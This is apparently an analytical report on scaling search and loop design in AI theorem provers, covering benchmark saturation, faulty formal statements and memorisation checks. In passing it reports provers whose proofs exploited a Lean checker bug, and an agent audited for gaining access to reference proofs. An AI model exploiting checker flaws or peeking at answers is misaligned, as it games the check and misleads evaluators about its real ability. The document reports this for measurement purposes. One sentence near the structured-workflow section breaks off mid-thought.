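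The developers report diminishing returns on every benchmark. On ProofNet, going from 8 to 16 drafts added 2.1 points. The next three doublings added 1.4 points each on average, and the last one added 0.9. If scaling were log-linear, each doubling would have added the same amount.

According to the developers, the curve levelled off sooner on miniF2F and ProverBench, while PutnamBench kept improving at a steadier rate. They attribute this to the amount of room left for improvement. Whether PutnamBench gained the most or the least from more search depends on the measure. Its gain was the smallest of the five both in percentage points and as a share of the remaining failures. Relative to its starting point, its gain was the largest, since the number of solved problems rose from about 43 to 76 out of 672.

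BestPass also slightly overstates performance, because the team picked the best combination after seeing the results. At 256 drafts on PutnamBench, chains of eight solved 11.3% and chains of sixteen solved 10.7%. Someone choosing in advance might have got the lower figure.

Solve rates can nearly stop rising with more search long before the benchmark runs out of solvable problems. Wang and colleagues varied the number of simulations in their AlphaProof-style search while keeping the network and the method the same. They used a small network of 1.7 billion parameters and ran 32 separate searches on each miniF2F problem. The prover solved 194 of the 244 problems with 2,048 simulations per search, 194 with 4,096, and 195 with 8,192.

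Quadrupling the budget therefore added one problem, or 0.4 points. The benchmark left room for improvement, since OProver solves over 90% of it. This network seems to have been far from solving almost all the remaining problems. Together, the versions of the network saved during training solved 198 problems, or 81.1%, so earlier versions contributed more new proofs than the extra simulations did.

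Fourfold is a narrow range, and 32 searches per problem is already a substantial budget, so extra simulations might have helped the prover more if it had started with fewer. Simulations are also an inconsistent unit of compute, because the network learned during training to put more work into each tactic, including calls to Lean's automated solvers. A later simulation could therefore accomplish more but also take longer to run.

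### Earlier counts of attempts

Older work offers less evidence about search, partly because researchers were mostly trying to train better models. GPT-f, a language model from 2020, helped show that a network could write formal proofs, and HyperTree Proof Search combined a network with tree search in 2022. *NanoProof* (2026), which compares the compute used by different provers, lists 1,260 days on an Nvidia A100 chip for training HyperTree Proof Search and treats the compute for running it as negligible.

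Later whole-proof systems made thousands of attempts per problem. For the largest version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, *OProver* lists a miniF2F solve rate of 82.4% after 32 attempts, and *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) lists 88.9% after 8,192. The corresponding figures for the 32-billion-parameter version of Goedel-Prover-V2 are 85.8% and 92.2%. Both models gained about 6.5 points from 256 times as many attempts, or 2.7 points per tenfold increase. The 4-billion-parameter Pythagoras-Prover gained less per tenfold increase, 2.0 points, going from 86.1% after 32 attempts to 89.8% after 2,048.

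These estimates are rough because the two ends of each comparison come from different papers, which can report different results for the same model. Wang and colleagues list the smaller Goedel-Prover-V2, with 8 billion parameters, at 84.6% on miniF2F with 32 attempts, a result they took from earlier work. When OProver's developers tested the same model themselves with 32 attempts, they got 79.4%. This 5.2-point difference is nearly as large as the apparent gain from 256 times as many attempts.

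A prover can score low even with many attempts. The Self-play Theorem Prover solved 8 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench with 3,200 attempts at each.

### More verified steps, few more proofs

A prover can get further in its proofs without completing many more of them. *ProofEvolve* (Ye, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that splits a theorem into subgoals, repairs failed steps and reuses lemmas it has already proved. Lean checks each change, so the researchers can count verified steps even in proofs the system never finishes.

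They ran it with five open-weight models, varying how much some of them reasoned before answering, for a total of eight configurations. Each configuration attempted 485 competition problems three times at each of four budgets. The smallest budget allowed 3 calls to the model, 15 calls to Lean, 100,000 tokens and seven and a half minutes per problem. The largest allowed eight times as much of each.

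The number of verified steps per problem rose with the budget in seven of the eight configurations. For Qwen3.5-397B with reasoning on, it rose from an average of 1.3 to 6.4. The exception was gpt-oss-120b at low reasoning effort, which stayed close to zero.

The solve rates are much less encouraging. The next table gives the number of successful runs, out of 1,455 scheduled, for each configuration and budget, where 1× is the team's reference budget.

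| Configuration | 0.25× | 0.5× | 1× | 2× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 3 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, reasoning | 3 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, instant | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| GLM-5.1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, medium effort | 6 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Qwen3.6-35B, reasoning | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Qwen3.6-35B, instant | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, low effort | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

Only Kimi-K2.6 and Qwen3.5-397B did clearly better at the largest budget than at the smallest. Across all configurations, successful runs rose from 28 to 44. (The paper's text gives "from 2 to 44", but 2 is the number of different problems solved at the smallest budget.) The number of different problems solved at the four budgets, from smallest to largest, was 2, 6, 6 and 10. The runs at each budget were separate, and no model solved one problem at twice the reference budget that GLM-5.1 had solved at the reference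 budget.

The rise in verified steps is somewhat uncertain. The program that reads Lean's output stopped without recording a result whenever it reached an expression it could not handle, which happened more often in deeper searches. For Qwen3.5-397B with reasoning, 14 of the 1,455 results were missing at the smallest budget and 184 at the largest. Ye and colleagues warn that this may bias the averages upwards at large budgets. They also point out that they raised all four limits together, so the test can't show which one mattered.

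Ten solved problems out of 485 are too few to establish how the solve rate changes with more search. The test still gives reason for caution about using partial progress as a measure. In the team's plots, failed runs typically prove some of their subgoals and then stall. A proof that lacks one of its ten necessary lemmas is unfinished, and the missing lemma may be as hard as the theorem.

### What a sweep can establish

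A sweep that keeps the network, method and problems fixed gives direct evidence of the effect of extra search. When the gain is only a few problems, one needs repeated runs to distinguish it from luck. The AlphaProof table and the Seed-Prover 1.5 curve show what a team can achieve with more compute when it may also change how it uses that compute. That may be more useful for forecasting results, but the gains cannot be credited to search alone.

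Slopes from different sweeps are harder to compare. On miniF2F, a tenfold increase in search raised OProver's solve rate by about 3.5 points and those of the whole-proof systems by 2 to 3 points, while Wang and colleagues' prover gained 0.4 points from a fourfold increase. OProver had the steepest slope even though it had the fewest problems left to solve. Its use of Lean's error messages might explain this, but the sweeps also cover different budgets, from 8 drafts to 32 searches of 8,192 simulations. Moalla and colleagues note that researchers have very rarely compared provers at equal compute.

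Even if solve rates rise reliably with search compute, they may rise too slowly to matter in practice. In IMO combinatorics, AlphaProof's last tenfold increase in search compute raised its solve rate by 2.7 percentage points, to 20.3%. At that rate, it would need another eleven tenfold increases to solve half the problems, or about 50 trillion TPU-days per problem. Any large improvement in combinatorics would therefore have to come from a better prover or a better search method.

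## How much depends on the way search is spent and on the model behind it?

A prover's score can rise because it has a larger compute budget, uses the same budget better, or has a better model writing the proofs. A larger budget moves the prover along its existing curve of score against search compute, while the other two shift the curve. Forecasters need to know which of these happened, because a laboratory can buy more compute at any time but has to wait for a better model or think of a better method.

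Published comparisons often change several of these at once. In *OProver*, for instance, the 32-billion-parameter prover solved 11.3% of PutnamBench when it could respond to Lean's error messages and 7.0% when it could not. Both results use 32 samples, but a sample with error messages can contain several successive drafts rather than just one, so part of the 4.3-point difference may come from writing more drafts.

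### Thinking longer or trying more often

*EconProver* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of using tokens with the same model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a small open prover with two modes. In the short mode, it writes the Lean proof straight away and uses 443 tokens on average. In the long mode, it reasons first and uses an average of 4,488 tokens.

On miniF2F, one long attempt solved 58.6% of the problems. Eight short attempts solved 63.1% and used about a fifth fewer tokens. Sixteen short attempts solved 65.6%.

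The advantage of short attempts does not last. Going from 64 to 128 short attempts added only 1.1 points, and going from 32 to 8,192 added about 7. Making 32 attempts in the long mode instead of the short one added 7.5 points, using about 4% of the tokens that 8,192 short attempts would need.

One reason is that the short attempts resemble each other. Li and colleagues found that a proof's opening, its first 20 tokens, largely determined the approach it took. The solve rate rose as the attempts covered more distinct openings, but after about 32 attempts, most new attempts repeated earlier openings. Long reasoning helped most on olympiad-type problems and only modestly on easier ones.

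The team then trained the prover to choose when to reason at length, which it did in only 14.8% of attempts. With 32 attempts per problem, it solved 75.4%, compared with 75.8% when it always reasoned at length, and the average attempt fell from 4,488 tokens to 1,186. With further training to make the attempts more varied, a version built on Goedel-Prover-V2-8B came within half a point of the original's solve rate using 12% of the tokens. These savings are hard to classify as better search or a better model, because the team had to retrain the model to make it use tokens more efficiently.

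### Repairing a draft or starting again

OProver also compares long and short chains of repairs, up to a length of 16, at the same total number of drafts. On four of its five benchmarks, chains of 16 did best at every total budget of 16 or more drafts. On PutnamBench, the hardest of the five, chains of eight did best.

The developers attribute this to the low success rate of each chain on PutnamBench. If each chain succeeds 1% of the time, halving the number of chains nearly halves the chance of a proof, so the longer chains must be almost twice as likely to succeed to make up for it. With a 50% success rate, going from 16 chains to 8 lowers the overall chance by less than half a point, so longer repair can be worthwhile even if its benefit is small.

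The explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. At the largest budget, the difference on PutnamBench is about four problems out of 672. The test also included no chains longer than sixteen, so the best length on the other benchmarks could be longer.

Whether repair is worthwhile also depends on the model. *LEAP* compares 128 fresh attempts with a single attempt followed by up to 20 revisions, which is at most about a sixth as many drafts, on the 30 basic problems of its olympiad benchmark. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 20.0% with fresh attempts and 36.6% with revisions. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, which its developers trained specifically to write Lean proofs, went from 10.0% to 6.6%. That drop is a single problem, and revision used far fewer drafts, so repair was not necessarily worse for Goedel per draft, but it clearly did not help Goedel as much as it helped Gemini.

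### h1 and its loop

Moalla and colleagues built h1 to test how far a general-purpose model can get in a simple loop if nobody prescribes a proof strategy. The model starts with a Lean file containing the theorem and edits the file a few lines at a time. After each edit, Lean compiles the file and returns the errors and remaining goals. The model can also search Mathlib, look up definitions and test Lean snippets separately. It decides when to use these tools and whether to split the theorem into lemmas.

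An iteration ends when the model submits the file or reaches a turn limit. If an independent check rejects the proof, another call to a language model summarizes from the transcript what the prover has established, what went wrong and which lemmas were useful. The next iteration begins with the current file and this summary. The loop continues until a proof passes or the money runs out.

The instructions are long and stress persistence. They tell the prover to ignore whether a problem is open, and the summarizing model not to pass on any claim that a problem is impossible, because the prover tends to accept such claims as fact and stop. On six research problems, with a cap of $150 per attempt, one attempt with the detailed instructions did better than six attempts with one-line instructions.

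The team sets a cost cap and counts the problems h1 solves within it. The average cost includes failed attempts, whose spending counts up to the cap. With DeepSeek V4 Flash on PutnamBench, h1 solved 69.5% of problems at an average of $0.40 per problem and 89.0% at $1.08. That rise is equivalent to about 45 percentage points per tenfold increase in cost, far steeper than in any sweep described earlier.

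Most of that steepness comes from plotting results against average cost. Raising the spending cap per problem adds no cost on problems the prover has already solved. Suppose 90 problems out of 100 cost $0.40 each and the other ten always reach the cap. Raising the cap from $1 to $10 then raises the average cost only from $0.46 to $1.36. A slope against average cost therefore can't be compared with a slope against the cap or a fixed number of drafts.

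### The same model in different loops

AxProverBase is another simple loop, without a prescribed proof strategy. Moalla and colleagues ran it and h1 on the same 100 PutnamBench problems, both with Gemini 3 Flash and a $20 cap. AxProverBase solved 18 problems, and h1 solved 69, including all 18 that AxProverBase solved.

On the 51 problems that only h1 solved, both loops called the model about equally often, averaging 287 calls for AxProverBase and 275 for h1. But AxProverBase writes a complete new proof after each round of feedback. It averaged 6.0 million output tokens per problem, compared with 0.63 million for h1. h1 took in 23 million input tokens, compared with 4 million for AxProverBase, but more than three-quarters of h1's input was cheap cached text.

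Problem B4 from 1972 is an extreme case. AxProverBase spent $20.01 on 287 compilations, of which 175 failed because of a bad library import and 84 because of syntax errors. h1 solved the problem for $0.15 with 20 edits. h1's file imports all of Mathlib from the start, which prevents such import errors.

Import errors caused 42.2% of AxProverBase's failed compilations with Gemini 3 Flash but only 0.6% with Claude Opus 4.5. The gap between the 18 problems AxProverBase solved with Gemini and the 69 h1 solved is therefore partly due to AxProverBase working poorly with that model, although h1 also did better in the other five model settings the team tried. Which model did better also depended on the loop. Opus beat Gemini in AxProverBase, but in h1 with a $20 cap, Gemini solved 69 problems and Opus, which costs eight to ten times as much per token, solved 61.

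Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, is a closer comparison. On FATE-X, a set of 100 algebra problems at or above the level of PhD qualifying exams, Claude Code with Opus 4.8 solved 63 using its own tools and 73 using h1's tools and instructions, while h1 solved 83. In Claude Code the model can stop after the checker rejects a proof, whereas h1 always starts another round. Claude Code also submitted an unchanged file 170 times on one problem.

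The team also varied parts of h1, using Gemini 3 Flash on the 100 PutnamBench problems and Gemini 3.1 Pro on FATE-X.

| Version of h1 | PutnamBench subset | FATE-X |
|---|---|---|
| All tools | 69 | 63 |
| File editing and compiling only | 49 | 49 |
| Summary after every turn | 50 | 39 |
| Summary after every 10 turns | 72 | 65 |
| Summary after every 200 turns | 60 | 52 |

Removing all the search tools and the ability to test fragments lowered performance, but restoring any one of these recovered most of the loss. Summarizing after every turn discards context that the model could have reused with little compute. Waiting 200 turns preserves that saving, but the model solves fewer problems as the context grows. Most of these figures come from single runs, so a difference of three problems could easily be chance, though a difference of twenty is less likely to be.

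More reasoning at each step can also make the whole search cheaper. With Gemini 3.1 Pro at low reasoning effort, h1 solved 89 of the PutnamBench problems at an average of $20.63. At high effort it solved 99 at $5.34, because it needed far fewer compilations.

### One long attempt or several

h1 can keep a single attempt going for days, so one can ask whether to extend an attempt or start another. Moalla and colleagues tested this on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. They chose six that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus had worked on and used the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, making 16 attempts at each problem. AlphaProof Nexus has a basic version, which is a simple loop like h1, and a full version, which evolves a population of proof sketches and also calls on AlphaProof.

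On five of the problems, 82.5% of h1's attempts ended in a proof, at an average cost of $138 including failures. Running three attempts in parallel and stopping them all when one succeeded cost $202 to reach at least that success rate.

The cost comparison with AlphaProof Nexus counts only successful searches, because its developers did not publish the cost of failed ones. A single h1 attempt reached 82.5% at $121. Three attempts by the basic version of AlphaProof Nexus reached 75.4% at $191, and one attempt by the full version reached 76% at $317.

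Repeated attempts still raised the success rate. The team's figures imply that three h1 attempts, each with its full allowance, would prove one of these five problems about 96% of the time. The best number of attempts for a given spend also varied by problem. On Erdős 152, ten parallel attempts did better than any smaller number at a spend of $483.

An invented example from the paper shows how two attempts can succeed more often than one and cost less. Suppose an attempt finds a proof for $1 with probability 0.8, finds one for $100 with probability 0.1, and otherwise fails after $100. A single attempt succeeds 90% of the time and costs $20.80 on average. Two parallel attempts succeed 99% of the time and cost $9.92 on average, because a quick success in one usually cuts short an expensive search in the other. Leaving out runs that find no proof lowers these averages to $12 and $8, which hides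 much of the single attempt's extra cost.

The Erdős result is also narrow. It covers five problems, and the team left out the sixth because h1 never solved it. AlphaProof Nexus had already solved all of them, so they were within reach of similar methods.

*EconProver* reports that eight short attempts beat one long one, whereas in h1 one long attempt beat three shorter ones. These results can both be true because "long attempt" means different things in the two papers. In *EconProver*, it is a single chain of reasoning that ends in one proof, which Lean checks once. In h1, the model gets feedback from Lean throughout the attempt and can abandon one approach for another, so a long attempt contains many tries, and the model can use what it learned from earlier ones in later ones.

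The problems also differ in how much a fresh start loses. Most miniF2F problems need a proof of only a few hundred tokens, so starting again loses very little. On a research problem, the prover may have spent hours proving lemmas before it reaches the main theorem, and a fresh start discards them. Hasan and colleagues modelled the same distinction, between finding a strategy and completing the proof, for informal proofs. Even on miniF2F, long reasoning became the better choice once short attempts had solved the easier problems.

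### The case for structured workflows

Many provers prescribe a strategy, as Seed-Prover 1.5 does with its outlines and lemmas. Moalla and colleagues argue that developers should try a strong model in an efficient simple loop before building such a workflow. They base this on the "bitter lesson", Richard Sutton's 2019 argument that general methods which use more computation eventually beat methods built around human knowledge.

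Their best evidence is a comparison with Goedel-Architect, which plans lemmas in this way. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, Goedel-Architect solved 75.6% of PutnamBench for $0.44 per problem, and h1 matched that rate for $0.46. Goedel-Architect solved 597 problems for $1.47 each when it had four attempts and informal proofs to start from. h1 solved 598 with one attempt per problem, for an estimated $1.08 each.

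I would call this a tie, were it not for the baseline: -->

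## What does a benchmark still show once it is nearly solved?

When miniF2F appeared in 2021, the best prover solved 29.2% of its test problems. Four years later the best result was 99.6%, as Manrique, Xia and Szeider (2026) note in *SqueezeBench*. With 244 test problems, that is all but one. PutnamBench filled up much faster. Moalla and colleagues list the dated results of one system, Aleph Prover from the company Logical Intelligence:

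| Result as of | Solved | Solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2025 | 500 of 660 | 75.8% |
| 22 December 2025 | 637 of 672 | 94.8% |
| 6 January 2026 | 668 of 672 | 99.4% |
| 25 August 2026 | 672 of 672 | 100% |

Part of this rise came from more search, because Aleph's developers reran it with larger budgets on the problems it had missed. By October 2026, Manrique and colleagues had counted four systems with full scores. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) reports one of these results. Its prover used Claude Opus 5, and when a problem asks for an answer, the statement it started from already included that answer.

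Older papers use 660 problems and newer ones use 672, probably because the current version includes the twelve problems from the 2025 Putnam. Those twelve are 1.8% of the benchmark, which hardly matters at a solve rate of 75% but is three times the gap between scores of 668 and 672.

The last few problems also differ from the rest. h1 first solved 670 problems and missed two. The maintainers then corrected the formal statement of one of these, Problem A5 from 2013, and h1 proved the new version in seven of eight attempts. It proved the other, Problem A6 from 2021, in one of eight attempts. These sixteen attempts cost $7,939, more than the whole benchmark had cost until then.

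### What a ceiling does to a search curve

A search curve that flattens near 100% can mislead a forecaster in either direction. On a hypothetical benchmark, for example, every tenfold increase in search budget might multiply the ratio of solved to unsolved problems by four.

| Budget | Solve rate | Gain in points | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9% | | −2.77 |
| 10 | 20.0% | 14.1 | −1.39 |
| 100 | 50.0% | 30.0 | 0.00 |
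| 1,000 | 80.0% | 30.0 | 1.39 |
| 10,000 | 94.1% | 14.1 | 2.77 |
| 100,000 | 98.5% | 4.3 | 4.16 |

Someone with data only for budgets from 10 to 1,000 would see a straight line rising 30 points per tenfold increase. Extending that line gives 110% at a budget of 10,000. The next tenfold increase in budget, to 100,000, removes 74% of the remaining failures, a larger share than any earlier step. But someone who started measuring at 10,000 would see a gain of only 4.3 points and might conclude that search had nearly stopped helping.

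The log-odds of a solve rate s, ln(s/(1 − s)), have no upper limit, so a straight line fitted to them never predicts a solve rate above 100%. On this benchmark they rise by 1.39 with every tenfold increase. Log-odds also make it easier to compare benchmarks with different solve rates. In the OProver sweep, going from 8 to 256 drafts added 5.3 points to a solve rate of 87.5% on miniF2F and 4.9 points to a solve rate of 6.4% on PutnamBench. In log-odds, these gains are almost identical, at 0.61 and 0.62, and are the largest among the five benchmarks.

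But a real curve may not be straight in log-odds. On the imaginary benchmark described earlier, with evenly spread difficulty, the solve rate rises by the same number of percentage points with each tenfold increase in attempts. Its log-odds rise by about 0.7 per tenfold increase in the middle of the curve and by 2.2 between 100,000 and a million attempts. A straight line in log-odds also implies that the solve rate eventually approaches 100%, which can't happen if some of the benchmark's statements are false.

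Log-odds are also very sensitive to luck near the top. On PutnamBench, going from 670 solved problems to 671 raises the log-odds by 0.69, as much as going from 336 to 448. With all 672 solved, the log-odds are infinite. So a forecaster who has only scores above 99% can't recover a trend by rescaling them.

### What remains to measure

A nearly solved benchmark can still show differences in cost between provers. *Numina Fuse* (Asher, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gave seven language models one attempt at each of 52 lemmas from finished Lean projects. The models solved between 45 and 52, and the team does not think a single run can rank models that scored 49, 51 and 52. The cost per solved lemma, including failed attempts, ranged from $0.041 to $0.526. Doubao Seed 2.1 Turbo, the only model to solve all 52, cost $0.080 per lemma.

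A full score makes costs easier to compare. If two provers solve every problem, neither can look cheap by solving only the easy ones, and the cost per problem attempted equals the cost per problem solved. The number of compilations also measures effort without relying on prices. In the full-score run with Opus 5, the median problem took 7 compilations and the hardest took 56.

One prover may solve few of the problems in a benchmark that another has nearly solved. PutnamBench can still measure progress in small open models such as OProver, which solved only about one problem in nine.

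### Statements that are false or too easy

Some of the last problems left on a benchmark are unsolved because their formal statements are false. The prover in *Maestro* (2026) found Lean disproofs of 22 benchmark statements, including two in PutnamBench. One of the two is Problem B3 from 2017, about a power series f whose coefficients are all 0 or 1. Given that f(2/3) = 3/2, contestants must show that f(1/2) is irrational. The Lean file has `f 1/2`, which Lean parses as f(1)/2. The series diverges at 1, and Lean assigns the value 0 to a divergent sum, so the formal statement is that 0 is irrational. A prover can get credit for this problem only if someone corrects the file or the scoring counts disproofs.

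Six of the 22 false statements are in FATE-X. Without credit for disproofs, the highest possible score on that version is 94 out of 100. h1 with GPT-5.6 Sol has solved 90, so it may have only four problems left to solve rather than ten.

Other mistakes make a problem too easy. A formalizer may write contradictory hypotheses or leave out half of the question, such as the part asking when equality holds in an inequality. Lean's arithmetic can also cause errors, because subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 is 0, and division by zero also gives 0.

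In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks on about 10,000 statements from 13 versions of five benchmarks and found machine-checked evidence of 398 defects. These figures do not give an error rate, because the same problem can appear in several versions and half of the defects are uses of axioms in one benchmark, ProverBench.

To see how much such defects matter, the team corrected 20 unprovable statements by hand. Two small provers had solved none of the originals, but one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two. Correcting statements that were too weak lowered solve rates on ProofNet. The two kinds of error can partly cancel in the total score, so a believable total is no evidence that the statements are sound.

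Corrections also make old and new scores harder to compare. Ammanamanchi and colleagues list five widely used versions of miniF2F, and researchers often do not specify which one they used. The automatic checks certified 13 defects in an early Lean 4 version and none in the version from the company Harmonic. When scores differ by a point or two, the choice of version could account for the whole difference.

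Language models can help find bad statements, but they raise many false alarms. In a test on 92 problems with known errors, GPT-5.2 caught 91% of them, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. Google DeepMind's *Formal Conjectures* project uses provers for the same purpose. According to *Formal Conjectures* (2026), maintainers inspect the proofs and disproofs that AlphaProof finds, and contributors have fixed 291 misformalizations so far. This method works best on statements that are easy to prove or refute, so a wrong statement that is as hard to settle as the correct one can go unnoticed.

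Even when a problem is stated correctly, its proof can be trusted only if the checker is sound. Lean versions before 4.20.0 had a bug that let one tactic report success without a complete proof. At least three of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's claimed proofs relied on this bug, one in miniF2F and two in PutnamBench.

### Solutions the model has already seen

Solutions to old Putnam and IMO problems are public, and a language model may have been trained on them. Most are in ordinary language, so the model still has to write the Lean proof. But a remembered idea can save a lot of search, as the short strategies did for GPT-5.5 in the experiments of Hasan and colleagues. A search curve on old problems may therefore start higher or rise more steeply than the same prover's curve on equally hard new ones.

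In *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, the research organization Epoch AI gave Google's model two problems from the 2024 IMO. Because these problems were public before the model's training data ended, a correct solution would have shown only that the model could reproduce known results. The model failed all ten attempts at each problem, which is informative whether or not it had seen the solutions.

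The best check for memorization is to use problems newer than the model. Moalla and colleagues tested h1 with GPT-5.2 on the 2025 Putnam and with GPT-5.6 Sol on the 2026 IMO. It solved every problem in both, which makes it hard to attribute its PutnamBench score to memory alone. But the Putnam has only twelve problems and the IMO six, and a new problem can still resemble an old one.

Agents with internet access can also look up a solution during the test. *Beyond the Library* (2026) reports a test on 32 Putnam problems with all internet access switched off. This prevents lookups but doesn't remove what the model learned in training.

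Another check is to compare each new proof with a reference proof that the prover was not supposed to see. The audit for *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT* used near-perfect text matches to identify cases where the agent had gained access to the reference. Lower similarity scores are harder to interpret because short proofs often look alike. Asher and colleagues found between three and eight proofs per model that were identical to the originals, all one to three lines long. Text comparison also would not detect a model that remembers the idea of a proof but writes its own Lean code.

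### One run or the best of many

FormalQualBench contains 23 theorems at the level of PhD qualifying exams. h1 with Opus 4.6 solved 7, 6, 8 and 6 of them in four runs. Its best run matches the 8 that a rival system, OpenGauss, solved with the same model, but its average is 6.75. Moalla and colleagues publish all four results, so readers can see that the best score partly reflects luck.

Reporting only the best attempts can also hide costs. On the 2025 Putnam, h1 with Opus 4.7 solved 11 of the 12 problems in a single run. With up to four attempts per problem, it solved all 12 at $105.82 per problem. The team also reports a cost of $29.01 for the best of six attempts, again with all 12 solved, but that figure excludes the failed attempts.

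Pass@k avoids this if a paper states k and counts every attempt, but comparisons across different values of k are still misleading. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* lists the share of problems that each model had ever solved. ChatGPT Agent had solved 49% after 16 runs and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had solved 29% after one, so these numbers do not show which model was better. Many PutnamBench records are hard to compare for the same reason. Developers retry only the unsolved problems, so the easy ones may get one attempt and the last few may get dozens.

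### FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of math problems with short final answers, such as an integer. Its hardest part, Tier 4, began with 50 research-level problems that can take experts weeks to solve, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Two are public, and Epoch tests models on the other 48.

| Model | Score | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Best at launch, July 2025 | about 5% | |
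| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 10% | 5 of 48 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | 6 of 48 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | 15 of 48 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | 18 of 48 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 97.6% | 40 of 41 |

The first and last scores come from a September 2026 article by QbitAI, *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* The count of 40 of 41 is inferred from the percentage. Epoch considers the tier saturated.

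The last row uses a different set of problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes faults in two problems that had affected earlier scores. In June 2026, Epoch made much larger changes, correcting 12 of the 50 problems and removing 7 (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 2026). This left 43 problems, 41 of them not public.

The corrections account for at most 36 of the 60 points between GPT-5.4 Pro and Astra. Suppose that all 18 problems GPT-5.4 Pro solved are still in the set, and that it also answered all 12 corrected problems correctly but received no credit. Its score would then be 30 of 41, or 73%. Astra's remaining lead of 24 points, or ten problems, would still be a real improvement.

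Leaked solutions are a concern because OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has the solutions to 28 of the original 48 problems. Epoch keeps the other 20 to itself. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of those it did not. Leakage would produce the opposite pattern, though the difference is not statistically significant and the held-out problems may just be easier. Astra missed only one problem in total, and at least 13 held-out problems must remain after the removals. It therefore solved at least 12 problems whose solutions OpenAI did not have, unless OpenAI has since gained access to them.

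These scores still can't be compared directly with solve rates in Lean, because a model can give the right answer for the wrong reason. On one of the 2024 IMO problems that Epoch gave to Deep Think, the model produced the correct answer, 3, in four of its ten attempts, each time with completely incorrect reasoning.

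## How much can be read from a few contest years?

New contests improve on old benchmarks because models can't have memorized the solutions and have to prove each answer rather than just state it. But the IMO has only six problems a year and the Putnam twelve. The best AI result at the IMO rose from four problems in 2024 to five in 2025 and six in 2026. These scores are weak evidence of a trend, because each is consistent with a wide range of underlying solve rates and the conditions changed from year to year.

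### The record so far

| Contest | System | Solved | Time or cost | Who checked the proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO 2024 | AlphaProof with AlphaGeometry 2 | 4 of 6 | up to three days | two mathematicians, by IMO rules |
| IMO 2025 | Gemini Deep Think (Google) | 5 of 6 | two 4.5-hour sessions | IMO coordinators |
| IMO 2025 | experimental OpenAI model | 5 of 6 | two 4.5-hour sessions | former medalists, for OpenAI |
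| IMO 2025 | Seed-Prover 1.5 | 5 of 6 | up to 16.5 hours | Lean (geometry separately) |
| Putnam 2025 | Seed-Prover 1.5 | 11 of 12 | up to 9 hours | Lean |
| Putnam 2025 | AxiomProver | 12 of 12 | | Lean |
| Putnam 2025 | Numina-Lean-Agent | 12 of 12 | $1,800 cap | Lean |
| Putnam 2025 | h1 with GPT-5.2 | 12 of 12 | $565 in total | Lean |
| IMO 2026 | dots-note-3.0 (Xiaohongshu) | 6 of 6 | a set time limit | IMO organizers |
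| IMO 2026 | Celia (Huawei) | 6 of 6 | a set time limit | IMO organizers |
| IMO 2026 | AxiomProver | 6 of 6 | not reported | Lean |
| IMO 2026 | Humanfia with GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 of 6 | $21.23 per problem | Lean |
| IMO 2026 | h1 with GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 of 6 | about $8 per problem | Lean |

In 2024, the IMO's organizers gave Google DeepMind the problems. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, and Joseph Myers, who chaired that year's problem selection committee, scored its solutions. In 2025, IMO coordinators graded the proofs from Gemini Deep Think. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, DeepMind head Demis Hassabis called this the first official gold-level grading of an AI system.

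OpenAI did not enter the 2025 contest but ran its model on the problems itself, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). OpenAI said that three former IMO medalists graded the proofs, so its score of 35 out of 42 is a company claim, although it published the proofs for others to check. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (Ju, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists two more strong results on the same problems: a gold-level score by Harmonic's prover Aristotle, and five of the six problems solved by a procedure in which models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 check and refine their own proofs.

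For 2026, The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) reports perfect scores from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (RedNote). Companies received the problems only after the students took the exam and had to submit their solutions within a time limit. Xiaohongshu said it sent its solutions to the organizers for grading. The article includes no such statement from Huawei, but Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) describes both scores as officially graded.

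Both articles also mention a test by Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures. He gave the 2026 problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported that each scored 42 points. According to Jurnalul, agents based on Anthropic's Claude did the grading. These scores are weaker evidence than the official ones, because language models can accept wrong proofs and one of the four models was Anthropic's.

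The h1 runs on the 2026 IMO were not contest entries either. Moalla and colleagues set no time limit and used Lean statements that Axiom had written.

The Putnam results in the table are also based on proofs checked in Lean, so twelve proofs are not equivalent to an official score of 120. The best student in 2025 scored 110, according to MAA's *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition*. The 2026 exam is on 5 December 2026, so there are no results yet, and they may not be comparable with those from earlier years. Georgia Tech's *Putnam Competition* says the organizers have restructured the exam, although CU Boulder's *Putnam exam* still describes the usual two three-hour sessions.

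### How little six problems fix

Suppose the problems in a contest are random draws from a large pool of similar problems, and the system would solve a share p of that pool. The contest result is then an estimate of p, and a 95% interval gives the values of p that are reasonably compatible with it. These are exact (Clopper–Pearson) intervals:

| Result | 95% interval for p |
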